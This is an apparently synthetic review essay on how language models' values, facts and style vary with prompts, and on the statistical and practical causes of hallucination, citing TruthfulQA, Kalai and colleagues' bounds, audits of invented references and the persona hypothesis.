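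The language of a question can also change the values a model expresses. Kovač and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Arnav Arora, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Isabelle Augenstein translated questionnaires and found this effect in smaller models. The changes may not reflect good cultural adaptation. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), reviewing the same study in *Randomness, Not Representation*, note that the models' answers correlated only weakly with what people in the relevant countries had said in surveys.

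Khan and colleagues argue that much apparent cultural variation comes from the way researchers ask the questions. They gave five leading assistants of the time 180 opinion questions for which they had survey answers from 15 countries. They varied whether the options ran from most to least or from least to most, and whether the assistant had to give a number or the words of the answer. These changes often moved the models' average answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

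Roles also had an effect. In a second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models stated which version they preferred. The preferences changed significantly on three of the six dimensions when the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues hold that the three should agree about what makes a good letter, which is debatable. Asking the model to explain its reasons before giving a rating, without changing its role, also produced significant changes on three dimensions.

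The models did poorly when told directly to answer as people from each of the 15 countries would. Their answers were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. A prompt tuned by software on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.9. Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because a country's figures are averages over many people, and such averages are closer together than single answers are. Even so, a German survey would have been a better guide to Brazilian opinion than these models were when asked to answer as Brazilians.

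The clearest case is a claim by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently according to nationality. Khan and colleagues asked the model to compare lives in 11 countries. When they allowed only answers that favoured one side, its choices showed a ranking of countries, as in the original study, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. A small change in the test can therefore make a large cultural bias appear or disappear. The model may still have a leaning, since post-training may have taught it to take the neutral answer to such questions.

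Both groups of researchers observe that irrelevant changes alter the answers, but they disagree about what this means. The result about reversed options favours Khan and colleagues, because no community is known for listing its options from least to most. It doesn't refute the earlier study, in which averaging over 50 orders removed most of that effect. People who write C++ are a different group from people who write chat messages, but if the format brings out their perspective, the answers should move closer to those C++ programmers give in surveys. Kovač and colleagues did not check this, and they describe the shifts as hard to predict. Until someone shows that a shift brings the answers closer to those of an identifiable community, it seems safer to treat it as instability.

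Values may also be too loosely connected for a few clues to identify a culture. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by all six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the results were close to chance for both the human data and the models' answers. Even with perfect knowledge of the surveys, a model could therefore predict little about a country's other values from one opinion.

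In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight assistants, some of them specialised in role-play, detailed descriptions of 1,144 invented people. The descriptions combined 26 attributes, such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Each assistant filled in a 44-question personality test as each of these people. Even with this detail, the simulated population was less varied than a sample of 2,058 real respondents, a result the researchers call persona collapse.

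One measure, coverage, is the share of real respondents whose answers are close to those of at least one simulated person. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. A second measure estimates how many independent ways neighbouring respondents differ. It was 14.4 for people and between 4.6 and 7.3 for seven of the models. The eighth, a role-play model called MiniMax-M2-Her, scored 22.3 but had the lowest coverage, so its answers were varied but mostly unlike those of real people. Adding more simulated people barely helped. One model gave the middle answer to 84% of the questions.

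The same seven models exaggerated the traits that the descriptions mentioned, while much of the rest of each description had little effect. People described as high and low on a trait differed by 4 to 14 standard deviations, whereas psychologists call a difference of 2 huge. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the prompt stated the trait that the test then measured, and real groups such as men and women are not sorted by the trait being measured. Still, the pattern resembles the caricatures of rich and poor writers.

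On 131 moral questions, a simulated person's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in the answers. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so it is unclear how much politics should have mattered. The model that gave so many middle answers on the personality test used the widest range of answers on the moral questions, so a model's answers can collapse on one test without collapsing on another.

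### Facts

A question such as "What is the capital of China?" should have the same answer in every language. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, measured how far models meet this standard, whether or not the answers are right. From existing multilingual collections they selected 6,792 incomplete statements that were available in all of 17 languages. Each came with about ten candidate answers. For "Steve Jobs worked for", the candidates included Apple, Nintendo and Berlin. The model ranked the candidates by probability in each language, and the researchers compared the rankings. For one statement with N candidates, the consistency between two languages is

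$$\text{consistency} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,\frac{|A_j \cap B_j|}{j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{-k}}$$

where $A_j$ and $B_j$ are the top j candidates in the two languages. The fraction is the share of candidates that the two lists have in common, and the weights make the top of the ranking count most. With ten candidates, agreement on the first choice alone contributes 63% of the score. The measure, RankC, is the average over all statements.

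BLOOM-3b, an open multilingual model, scored 25% for consistency on average across pairs of languages. The score compares whole rankings of candidate answers, so it is not the share of questions on which the top answers matched. Two random orderings of ten candidates would score about 16%, so the model did only moderately better than chance. Consistency varied widely between languages. The model often gave the same answer in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, sometimes the same wrong one, while its answers in Hungarian and Greek tended to differ from those in other languages. Consistency tended to be higher between languages that share a script or an ancestry.

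A fivefold increase in size within the BLOOM family improved accuracy slightly but raised consistency by only about two percentage points. All of these models are small and old by current standards, so the trend may not extend to today's assistants. Qi and colleagues also used English statements to edit a few facts in a model by changing its internal numbers. The new facts carried over only to languages whose consistency with English was already high. This suggests that, in models of this kind, a fact learned in English isn't automatically available in Greek.

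RankC counts every difference as a failure, but some questions have different correct answers in different places. *XLQA* (Roh, Ju and Lee, 2025) gives the example "How long did it take the Twin Towers to be built?" An English speaker probably means the World Trade Center in New York, for which the paper's answer is 11 years. A Korean speaker may mean the LG Twin Towers in Seoul. A model that gave the New York figure in both languages would be consistent but could mislead the Korean speaker.

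To test for this, they took 3,000 English questions from existing collections and had GPT-4.1 translate them into seven more languages. They discarded a question if its meaning changed when GPT-4.1 translated any of the versions back into English. GPT-4.1 then searched the web for an answer suited to the places where each language is spoken, and human annotators checked the questions whose answers conflicted. They classed 2,356 of the 3,000 questions as sensitive to place, or 79% (the paper gives 73.9%). The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B, an open model, gave exactly the expected answer.

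| Language of the question | Same answer expected in all languages | Different answer expected in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| English | 59% | 38% |
| Vietnamese | 52% | 31% |
| Russian | 47% | 22% |
| Korean | 39% | 16% |
| Arabic | 37% | 12% |
| Chinese | 27% | 12% |

The first column is better evidence of wrong inconsistency, since these answers should not vary. Gemma matched the expected answer on 59% of the questions in English and 37% in Arabic, so it answered at least 22% of them correctly in English but not in Arabic. That share could be higher, because the model may have answered some questions correctly only in Arabic. Counting exact matches is harsh, particularly in Chinese, where the model often gave part of the expected wording. But a more lenient score based on shared words is still higher in English (72) than in Arabic (46).

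The fall from the first column to the second is less convincing as evidence of a lack of local knowledge, which is how Roh and colleagues interpret it. The score drops by 21 points in English, where a model with an American or British default should have an advantage, and by 23 points in Korean. The questions in the second column seem to be harder in general, or to have less reliable answer keys, and the extra loss outside English is small. Some of the supposed local differences may also be translation errors that escaped the checks. Arabic and Hebrew had the most conflicting answers, and the researchers also found mistranslated names and idioms most often in those two languages.

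GPT-4.1 scored 88% on average and did almost equally well in every language, but it had also supplied the reference answers, so this result is weak evidence of its consistency.

The language of a question also doesn't reliably show which place the question is about. People in many countries speak Arabic, and a Korean speaker may well be asking about New York. Qi and colleagues point to an earlier test, GeoMLAMA, in which the best language for getting a model's knowledge about a country was often not the country's own. To separate useful variation from error, a test would have to name the place in some questions and leave it out of others. When the place is left out, a good answer might ask which place the user means.

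### From the training text or from post-training?

The inconsistency in facts must come at least partly from pretraining, because Qi and colleagues found it in models that had not been trained as assistants. They also found that answers in Dutch agreed well with answers in other western European languages in two models but not in BLOOM, whose developers had included no Dutch in its training collection. So the amount of text in a language matters. This is a separate problem from the mixing of communities, since a model can fail in Dutch because its training text included too little Dutch, even if none of that text was false.

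The most direct evidence on style comes from comparing base models with the assistants made from them. In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) asked whether the paid workers who judge a model's replies in post-training pass on their own English to the model. He compared two generations of Meta's Llama models. Between their releases, the data company Scale AI closed its platform for such work in Nigeria, so the older model, Llama 2, might show Nigerian influence that Llama 3.1 lacks.

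Chooi generated text with the base and assistant versions of both models and counted pairs of adjacent words. He then measured how far each set of counts lay from samples of American and Nigerian English, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For each version he calculated

$$\Delta = d(\text{model},\ \text{American}) - d(\text{model},\ \text{Nigerian})$$

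so that a higher value means relatively closer to Nigerian English. The two base models had similar values. After post-training the value rose for Llama 2 and fell slightly for Llama 3.1. The Llama 2 assistant also avoided contractions, preferring "it is" to "it's", which fits the formal English that Nigerian schools teach.

The comparison of stages is sound, and it makes post-training the likely cause of the change. The case for attributing the change to Nigerian workers is much weaker. Chooi infers that Meta used Scale AI's Nigerian workers but has no record of it, and Meta may have changed many other things between the two models. The samples of English also differ in kind, since the Nigerian sample consists of written texts, while the word pairs typical of the American sample include "do you" and "I was", which suggest conversation and stories. So post-training may simply have made Llama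 2 more formal.

Mahapatra concludes the opposite, that post-training does not make the distortion worse, because he found no significant difference between base models and their assistants in the average ratio of features to human text. His figures for the four individual pairs support this conclusion less well than the average does.

| Model | Average ratio, base model | Average ratio, assistant |
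|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 |

In three of the four pairs the ratio more than doubled. A few features dominate these averages, which makes it hard for any difference to reach statistical significance. Headings alone account for about four fifths of the OLMo assistant's figure, but the average of its other features would still be roughly twice the base model's. So the data don't support the claim that post-training is harmless, though they do show that several base models already differ from the human sample. Some developers keep their training text secret, so Mahapatra had to use another public collection as the comparison for their models. Some of the difference for those models may come from the mismatch between that collection and the actual training text.

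Measurements of how often models write "delve" depend heavily on the prompts. In Mahapatra's test, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote "delve into" about 178 times as often as it appeared in the human text. In Chooi's test, the same base model produced two word pairs containing "delve" out of about 244,000, and the assistant model produced twelve. Mahapatra's result suggests that the habit comes from pretraining, while Chooi's suggests post-training, though Chooi considers his own counts too small to decide the matter.

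An experiment with forbidden words gives a stronger reason to suspect post-training. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) banned a single punctuation mark or common word from the output of seven assistants. The assistants' answers became 14 to 48% less comprehensive, while base models under the same ban showed no systematic loss. Letting the assistants generate in two passes recovered 59 to 96% of the lost length, so they had not lost the knowledge. Post-training probably ties good answers to a narrow template, which the ban breaks. This result concerns the form of answers in general and doesn't show that the template belongs to any one community.

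Post-training may still favour some communities. *Culture, Language, and Generative Language Models*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, claims that most collections of example instructions are automatic translations, almost always from North American English. Models trained on them could learn American ways of making a request or being polite in every language. The column includes no measurements, but the idea would be easy to test by training two copies of the same base model, one on translated instructions and the other on instructions written locally.

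The effects of pretraining and post-training are hardest to separate for values. Kovač and colleagues measured how well 16 models could take on a set of values on request. Their score is the average for the requested values minus the average for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. LLaMA-65B, a base model, scored at most 0.11 on any questionnaire, while a post-trained model of about the same size from the same family scored 0.52 on personal values. But post-training does not guarantee the skill, since several weaker assistants scored near zero. The base model may also have scored low partly because base models handle questionnaires badly. Even the best models did much worse on cultural values, with none scoring above 0.28.

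Post-training therefore contributes a good deal to deliberate shifts in values. Unrequested shifts, such as the effect of a C++ context on benevolence, could come from pretraining or post-training, since Kovač and colleagues demonstrated them mainly on ChatGPT and Khan and colleagues tested only assistants. Finding out would require asking a base model and the assistant made from it the same questions in the same irrelevant contexts.

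## Which hallucinations come from mixing sources, and which would occur anyway?

Mixing sources explains some kinds of false output well, but other kinds would occur even if one careful person had written the whole training text. When a factual answer changes with the language or wording of the question, a conflict between sources is a plausible cause. But models also generate claims that appear in no source, such as a birthday found on no web page.

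### Five causes of false answers

| Cause | Example of a false output | Why a model might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative falsehood | Cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. | Many people believe this and write it. |
| True in another place or period | You may not marry your first cousin in California. | Many other American states do forbid it. |
| Blend of contradictory sources | The lobby is on the first floor and the roof terrace on the ninth. | The lobby follows American numbering and the terrace British. |
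| Detail that the genre demands | An invented title for a real person's dissertation | Academic biographies usually give a title. |
| Rare fact | A wrong birthday for a little-known person | The training text gives the date once or never. |

GPT-3 gave the answers about knuckles and cousins in tests reported in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). *TruthfulQA* introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the training text, so both answers count as examples. The cousin answer has its own row here because the people who wrote the underlying text may have been right about another state. The same applies to text that was true when it was written, such as a page naming France as the football world champions.

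In a hypothetical building with ten levels, a terrace on the top level is on the tenth floor by American numbering and the ninth by British. A model that combines the British floor number with the American convention places the terrace one level too low, an error found in neither source. Direct evidence of such blends is scarce. A simulated Twitter user who lived in Jakarta but answered "England" when asked where they were from may be one example.

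Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give examples of the last two causes in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. Genre and rarity usually combine in such cases, because the genre requires a title or a date and the model has too little information to give the right one. Both causes lead to fabrication, a false detail that no training text contains.

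Some errors have nothing to do with sources. GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned to multiply reliably. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Kalai and colleagues point out that the model receives tokens such as "EEP" rather than single letters, and that a related model counted correctly after spelling the word out.

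### What TruthfulQA measures

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote them to target GPT-3. They tested a first batch on the largest GPT-3 model, dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, and kept the remaining 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more without testing them.

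In the main version of the test, the model writes its own answer and a person judges it. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. The standard is literal, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing, so a model could score 100% by always giving that answer. The judges therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

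The best model in 2021, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Larger models usually did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you can't see anything in it, while the largest repeated the superstition that you get seven years of bad luck.

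Lin and colleagues expected this pattern, because a larger model predicts human text better, including human mistakes. The form of their questions might also have confused the models, so they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference. Imitation therefore probably explains much of the result, although they inferred this from the models' behaviour and did not count how often the false answers occur in the training text.

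These findings are now mostly of historical interest, since post-training has reduced the repetition of common misconceptions. But the questions show two ways in which web text can lead a model to give false answers. The first is plain error, as with the knuckles, which text from a single author with the same belief would pass on too. The second involves fiction. Asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 named the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. This is a better example of harm from unlabelled mixing, because nobody had to be mistaken. A sentence that was fine in a story, or in a discussion of one, became false when the model gave it as an answer about the real world.

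TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, whose scores are easier to compute. The model doesn't write anything. Software calculates the probability it gives to each of a fixed list of true and false reference answers, and the score for a question is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{true}} p(a)}{\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{true}} p(a) + \sum_{a\,\in\,\text{false}} p(a)}$$

where p(a) is the probability of answer a given the question. A model can only fabricate when it composes an answer, and here Lin and colleagues have already written all the answers. Suppose a model has learned that knuckle-cracking is harmless, but would support the claim with a non-existent medical trial if it wrote freely. It could still get full marks. A good score means that the model prefers the true answers to some well-known errors, which says little about how often it invents a reference or a date. The written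 version can expose some inventions, but its general-knowledge questions seldom call for obscure details.

### Why facts without a pattern lead to errors

The main theory of fabrication compares writing with the seemingly easier task of telling valid texts from false ones. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that would do badly at telling them apart must also make errors when it writes, even if every training text is true.

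Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now build a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random. Use the language model as a classifier by calling a text valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items misclassified (the letters stand for "is it valid") and err is the probability that the model itself generates an error, then

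$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The classifier can fail by accepting errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors, the model must generate one of them more than a tenth of the time. The classifier can also fail by rejecting valid texts. If the rejected texts make up a tenth of the training distribution, a well-calibrated model must assign about a tenth of its own probability to texts below the threshold. Each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and there are few valid texts, so together they account for only a little of this, at most |V|/|E|, and errors account for the rest. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half of the test.

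The term δ measures poor calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Here the model only has to give the texts above the threshold about the same total probability as the training distribution does. Pretraining tends to achieve this, since a model that gave those texts too much or too little probability could lower its loss by rescaling.

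Birthdays are a good case for the theory because nothing else about a person predicts the date. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 800 concern 40 famous people, with 20 statements each, and 200 concern people mentioned only once. The share of statements about people mentioned once, known as the singleton rate, is 20%. (The share of people is much higher, 200 out of 240.)

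You can predict the model's errors from those 200 dates, even though it could memorise them, because they indicate how many people the text has missed. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't mention that person. So about one in five further statements from the same sources will concern somebody new. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much is unseen from how much has occurred only once. For a new person, any date the model gives has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the model gives a date as readily as the training text does, it will therefore be wrong on about 20% of all birthdays.

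The exact theorem includes some corrections. With N statements and a singleton rate sr, it holds with probability at least 99% that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

For a singleton rate of 20%, a billion statements and perfect calibration, this guarantees an error rate of at least 18.9%. With a million statements, the guaranteed minimum is only 7.7%. With the thousand statements in the example, there is no guaranteed minimum, although the reasoning about unseen people still applies.

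The theorem assumes that all the training statements are true, that there is one way to write each fact, and that each correct answer is random and independent of the others. It also assumes that questions about a person come up as often as that person does in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when such conditions fail, but errors could rise or fall when the last one does. If users ask mostly about celebrities, the model will make fewer errors than the bound suggests.

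Developers can give up calibration more easily than the bound's other assumptions. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, and it isn't calibrated to ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable and apply their bound only to base models.

### A corpus by one careful author

Suppose one biographer has written 100,000 encyclopedia entries, each about a different person. All are true and written in the same register, and each opens with a name, date of birth and occupation. A developer trains a model on these entries alone and has it write new ones.

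A model trained only on biographical entries will put a date of birth after each name, because every entry has one. If the name is new, the date will almost certainly be wrong. Each person appears once in the training text, so the singleton rate is 100%, and almost every new entry will contain a fabrication. The training text includes no forums, fiction or advertisements, and no part of it contradicts another.

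The biographer might sometimes write "date of birth unknown". The model would then learn to write this about as often as she does, which doesn't help much. She writes it when she couldn't find a date in the archives, but the model needs to write it about people missing from its training text. A model could also avoid errors by repeating her entries word for word, but it would then be a poor model of her writing because it would give no probability to her next entry.

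Hallucination therefore does not require pooling. But the biographer's corpus would prevent some of the other errors, because it contains no popular misconceptions to imitate and no fiction to mistake for fact, and it uses one convention for numbering floors. Outdated facts would remain, since an entry about a living person can become false after she writes it.

Pooling sources might even reduce fabrication. If several websites give the same person's birthday, that person is no longer a singleton, and the model has more chances to learn the date. But pooling also adds many people whom only one site mentions, so it could make fabrication more or less likely on the average birthday question.

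How many hallucinations come from pooling also depends on how hallucination is defined. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) excludes errors copied from the training text, such as "The Earth is flat". Under that definition, imitative falsehoods aren't hallucinations, so far fewer hallucinations can be attributed to mixing. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) notes that the earliest version of the theory has no independent notion of truth and counts anything the source of the training text might state as a fact. Applied to a web crawl, it would count a flat-earth forum's claims as facts, so it can't be used to measure how many false statements pooling adds.

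### Is ambiguous language the root?

*Beyond Hallucinations*, a 2025 preprint by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, argues that the root of hallucinations lies "in large part" in human language. It contrasts "2 + 2 = 4", which means the same everywhere, with words whose meaning depends on the speaker and the culture, such as the Greek *xenos*, which can mean an enemy, a stranger or a guest. People also exaggerate and retell their own stories inaccurately. A model trained on such material reproduces its distortions, and more data or computing power won't remove them.

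The view that hallucinations come from mixing sources fits part of the evidence well. Whether a sentence about the first floor is true depends on the convention for numbering floors, and a question about the Twin Towers has different right answers in New York and Seoul. Kalai and colleagues list the omission of such cases as a limitation of their statistical theory. They give the example of a user who asks about phones and means landlines, while the model answers about mobile phones. They define errors using only the prompt and the response, so a mismatch with what the user had in mind doesn't count.

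Ambiguity explains the other errors less well. Kalai's birthday is a single date, yet DeepSeek-V3 gave three false ones. Arithmetic is the preprint's own example of unambiguous language, but GPT-3 got a multiplication wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a conceptual argument and an analysis of one conversation, in which a Google engineer became convinced that the chatbot LaMDA was a person. This shows how a reader can mistake fluent text for evidence of an inner life, but one conversation can't establish what share of false statements comes from ambiguity. A fair test would compare models' error rates on questions with one possible reading and on equally obscure questions with several.

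### Invented references

Invented references are the best-documented fabrications, but the statistical theory doesn't fully explain them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the earlier version of the singleton result, for a model that writes without a prompt. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that a certain woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of such facts appear only once in the training text, about half of the facts of this kind that a calibrated model generates should be false. But a published article usually appears many times, in other papers' bibliographies, on its authors' websites and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason a model must invent references. They suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else.

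Language models sometimes invent references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. They looked up each title in databases of academic work and counted those that matched nothing. Some titles always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers took the rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025 this excess ranged from 0.21% of references in biology preprints to 1.91% in a collection of social science and law papers. For all of 2025, they estimated 146,932 invented references in the four collections they studied, assuming the trends up to August continued.

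The form of invented references supports the idea that models fill in the parts a genre requires. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews earlier tests, including one in which every fabricated citation paired a real journal's name with the title of a non-existent article. Journal names recur thousands of times in training text, far more often than any one article title. Authors' names follow a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues found that the names in invented references were 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real author. When they did match, those authors had published 68.8% more than authors in comparable real references. So models seem to use either familiar names or made-up ones. None of this requires a mixture of communities, since a model trained only on scientific papers would also learn that claims need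 references.

Invented references clearly exist, but their number is much less certain. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) reports a separate audit of biomedical papers, which found 4,046 fabricated references among 125.6 million, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. These figures imply that about 0.006% of references in 2025 were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for biomedical journal articles that August was 0.27%, roughly forty times as high. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) explains that Topaz's group used AI to set aside formatting discrepancies. The group may have discarded or missed some fabrications, while Zhao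 and colleagues' excess may include other kinds of error that became more common after 2022.

Smaller audits also found an increase. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identified nearly 300 papers with non-existent references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 such references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in 2026.

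More researchers now use the models, so these increases don't show that the models have got worse. Published papers also contain only the invented references that their authors failed to remove, and Topaz and colleagues note that paper mills and deliberate misconduct can produce fake references too. When researchers asked models directly for references in tests between 2023 and 2025, 19.9% to 91.4% of the references were invented, depending on the model and the date.

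### Errors about facts the model can recall

If models invent references to articles they have encountered many times, missing information can't be the only cause of error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a short biography that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one out. For example, a physicist who made major contributions but did *not* formulate special relativity could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The researchers also asked about the decisive facts separately.

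When eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had to answer 2,925 questions with only a name, their error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. Many errors concerned facts that the same model got right when asked about them separately. A second set of 500 questions asked about everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates on these questions ranged from 3.6% to 36.4% across the four model families.

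Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a sum over hidden tasks, much like the sum over hidden sources. Training text links relativity with Einstein so often that the association outweighs the word "not". The experiments support this explanation better than the theorem does. The theorem assumes that once the prompt has named the two candidates, the rest of it doesn't change which is more plausible, and this comes close to assuming that frequency in the training text decides the answer.

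These results are consistent with the bound for rare facts, which is only a minimum, but they are evidence that some hallucinations don't come from gaps in the training text. They don't suggest that pooling is the cause, since a single historian of physics would also write about Einstein and relativity far more often than about what Fermi did not do.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked for an obscure birthday, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point more on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who select models by these scores will favour those that guess.

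Of ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used all-or-nothing grading and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below an answer containing errors. They argue that adding a special test for hallucination won't change much while the main rankings continue to reward guessing.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should abstain. The argument that guessing raises scores under current grading is sound, but the evidence for the paper's wider claim is a survey of tests rather than an experiment in which a developer changed the grading. That claim is about why fabrication persists after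 pretraining, and it would apply equally to a model trained on the careful biographer's work.

### The cost of never being wrong

Das and Srivastava show that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training text. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, all training statements are true, so a model that never innovates never hallucinates. A model that does innovate will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the model cannot distinguish true statements it hasn't seen from false ones.

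One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakens as the training text grows, which left open the possibility that enough text would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava obtain a bound that doesn't weaken in this way, so more text alone won't help as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for most knowledge. A model that has never read where a Mr Nowak was born can still guess better than chance, because the surname is Polish. A model that has learned to add can correctly state a sum it has never seen. Real models can therefore say many new things that are likely to be true, and the theory applies mainly to details that follow no pattern.

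Staying close to the training text also limits what a model can say. Kalavasis and colleagues study a model that sees examples from an unknown language, meaning any set of valid statements, and has to produce new ones. As the number of examples grows, the model should stop producing invalid statements and should be able to produce every valid statement it hasn't seen, a property they call breadth. They prove that for most collections of possible languages, no model in a large class that includes next-token predictors can do both.

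Suppose a model learns from examples of valid statements, which are either all the whole numbers or all of them except one. If 17 hasn't appeared yet, it may be invalid, or it may appear later. The model could limit its errors by producing only numbers larger than any in its examples. It would eventually pass the invalid number, if there is one, and make no more mistakes, but it would never produce the smaller valid numbers still missing from its examples. A model with breadth has to include those numbers, so it risks including the invalid one.

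The proof concerns what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, and it doesn't show how much breadth a real chatbot must give up to avoid a given number of errors. It holds however many communities wrote the text. In the example, the model could have both properties if somebody told it that 17 was invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that such negative examples are enough for any countable collection of languages, and suggest that feedback during post-training could supply them.

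## Do models track how reliable a source is, and does that affect whether they answer truthfully?

Pretraining doesn't directly reward truth, but it might still teach a model to track something close to it. If accurate writers resemble one another, a model that infers who is writing could also infer how reliable they are. Experiments support this idea fairly well for claims that many people have written down, but they don't settle whether the model represents truth or only how people who are usually right tend to write.

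### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, ask why researchers can often tell from a model's internal state whether a statement is true, even though nobody labelled the training text as true or false. A model that merely reproduced that text would give the most frequent answer to a question, whether or not it was true.

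The persona hypothesis starts from the fact that no author is right about everything. A health agency may be reliable on vaccines and a newspaper on election results, so to form a general notion of truth, a model must connect authors who are right about different subjects. It can do this if they share visible features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Such authors form a truthful persona, and authors who spread misinformation may form an untruthful one. According to the hypothesis, a model infers from the prompt which persona is speaking and answers accordingly, which it can do only if the truthful authors in its training text share such features.

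In the sum over hidden sources, a persona is a group of sources with similar habits. If a model identifies a group like this from a remark about vaccines, it can predict what the group's members would write about the climate, even if the prompt never mentions the climate.

The hypothesis covers only falsehoods that the training text supports. Joshi and colleagues explicitly exclude fabrications.

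### Predicting a false answer from the question

If a model infers the persona from the prompt, its internal state before it answers should predict whether the answer will be true. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early assistant model, using TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. Another model judged whether each of Alpaca's answers was truthful. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict that judgment from Alpaca's internal state while it was reading the question.

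The probe's F1 score on questions held back from training peaked at about 65%, using a layer in the middle of the network. The probe did no better than chance on the instruction that preceded every question, but its score rose as the model processed more of the question. Including the answer as well improved the score only slightly.

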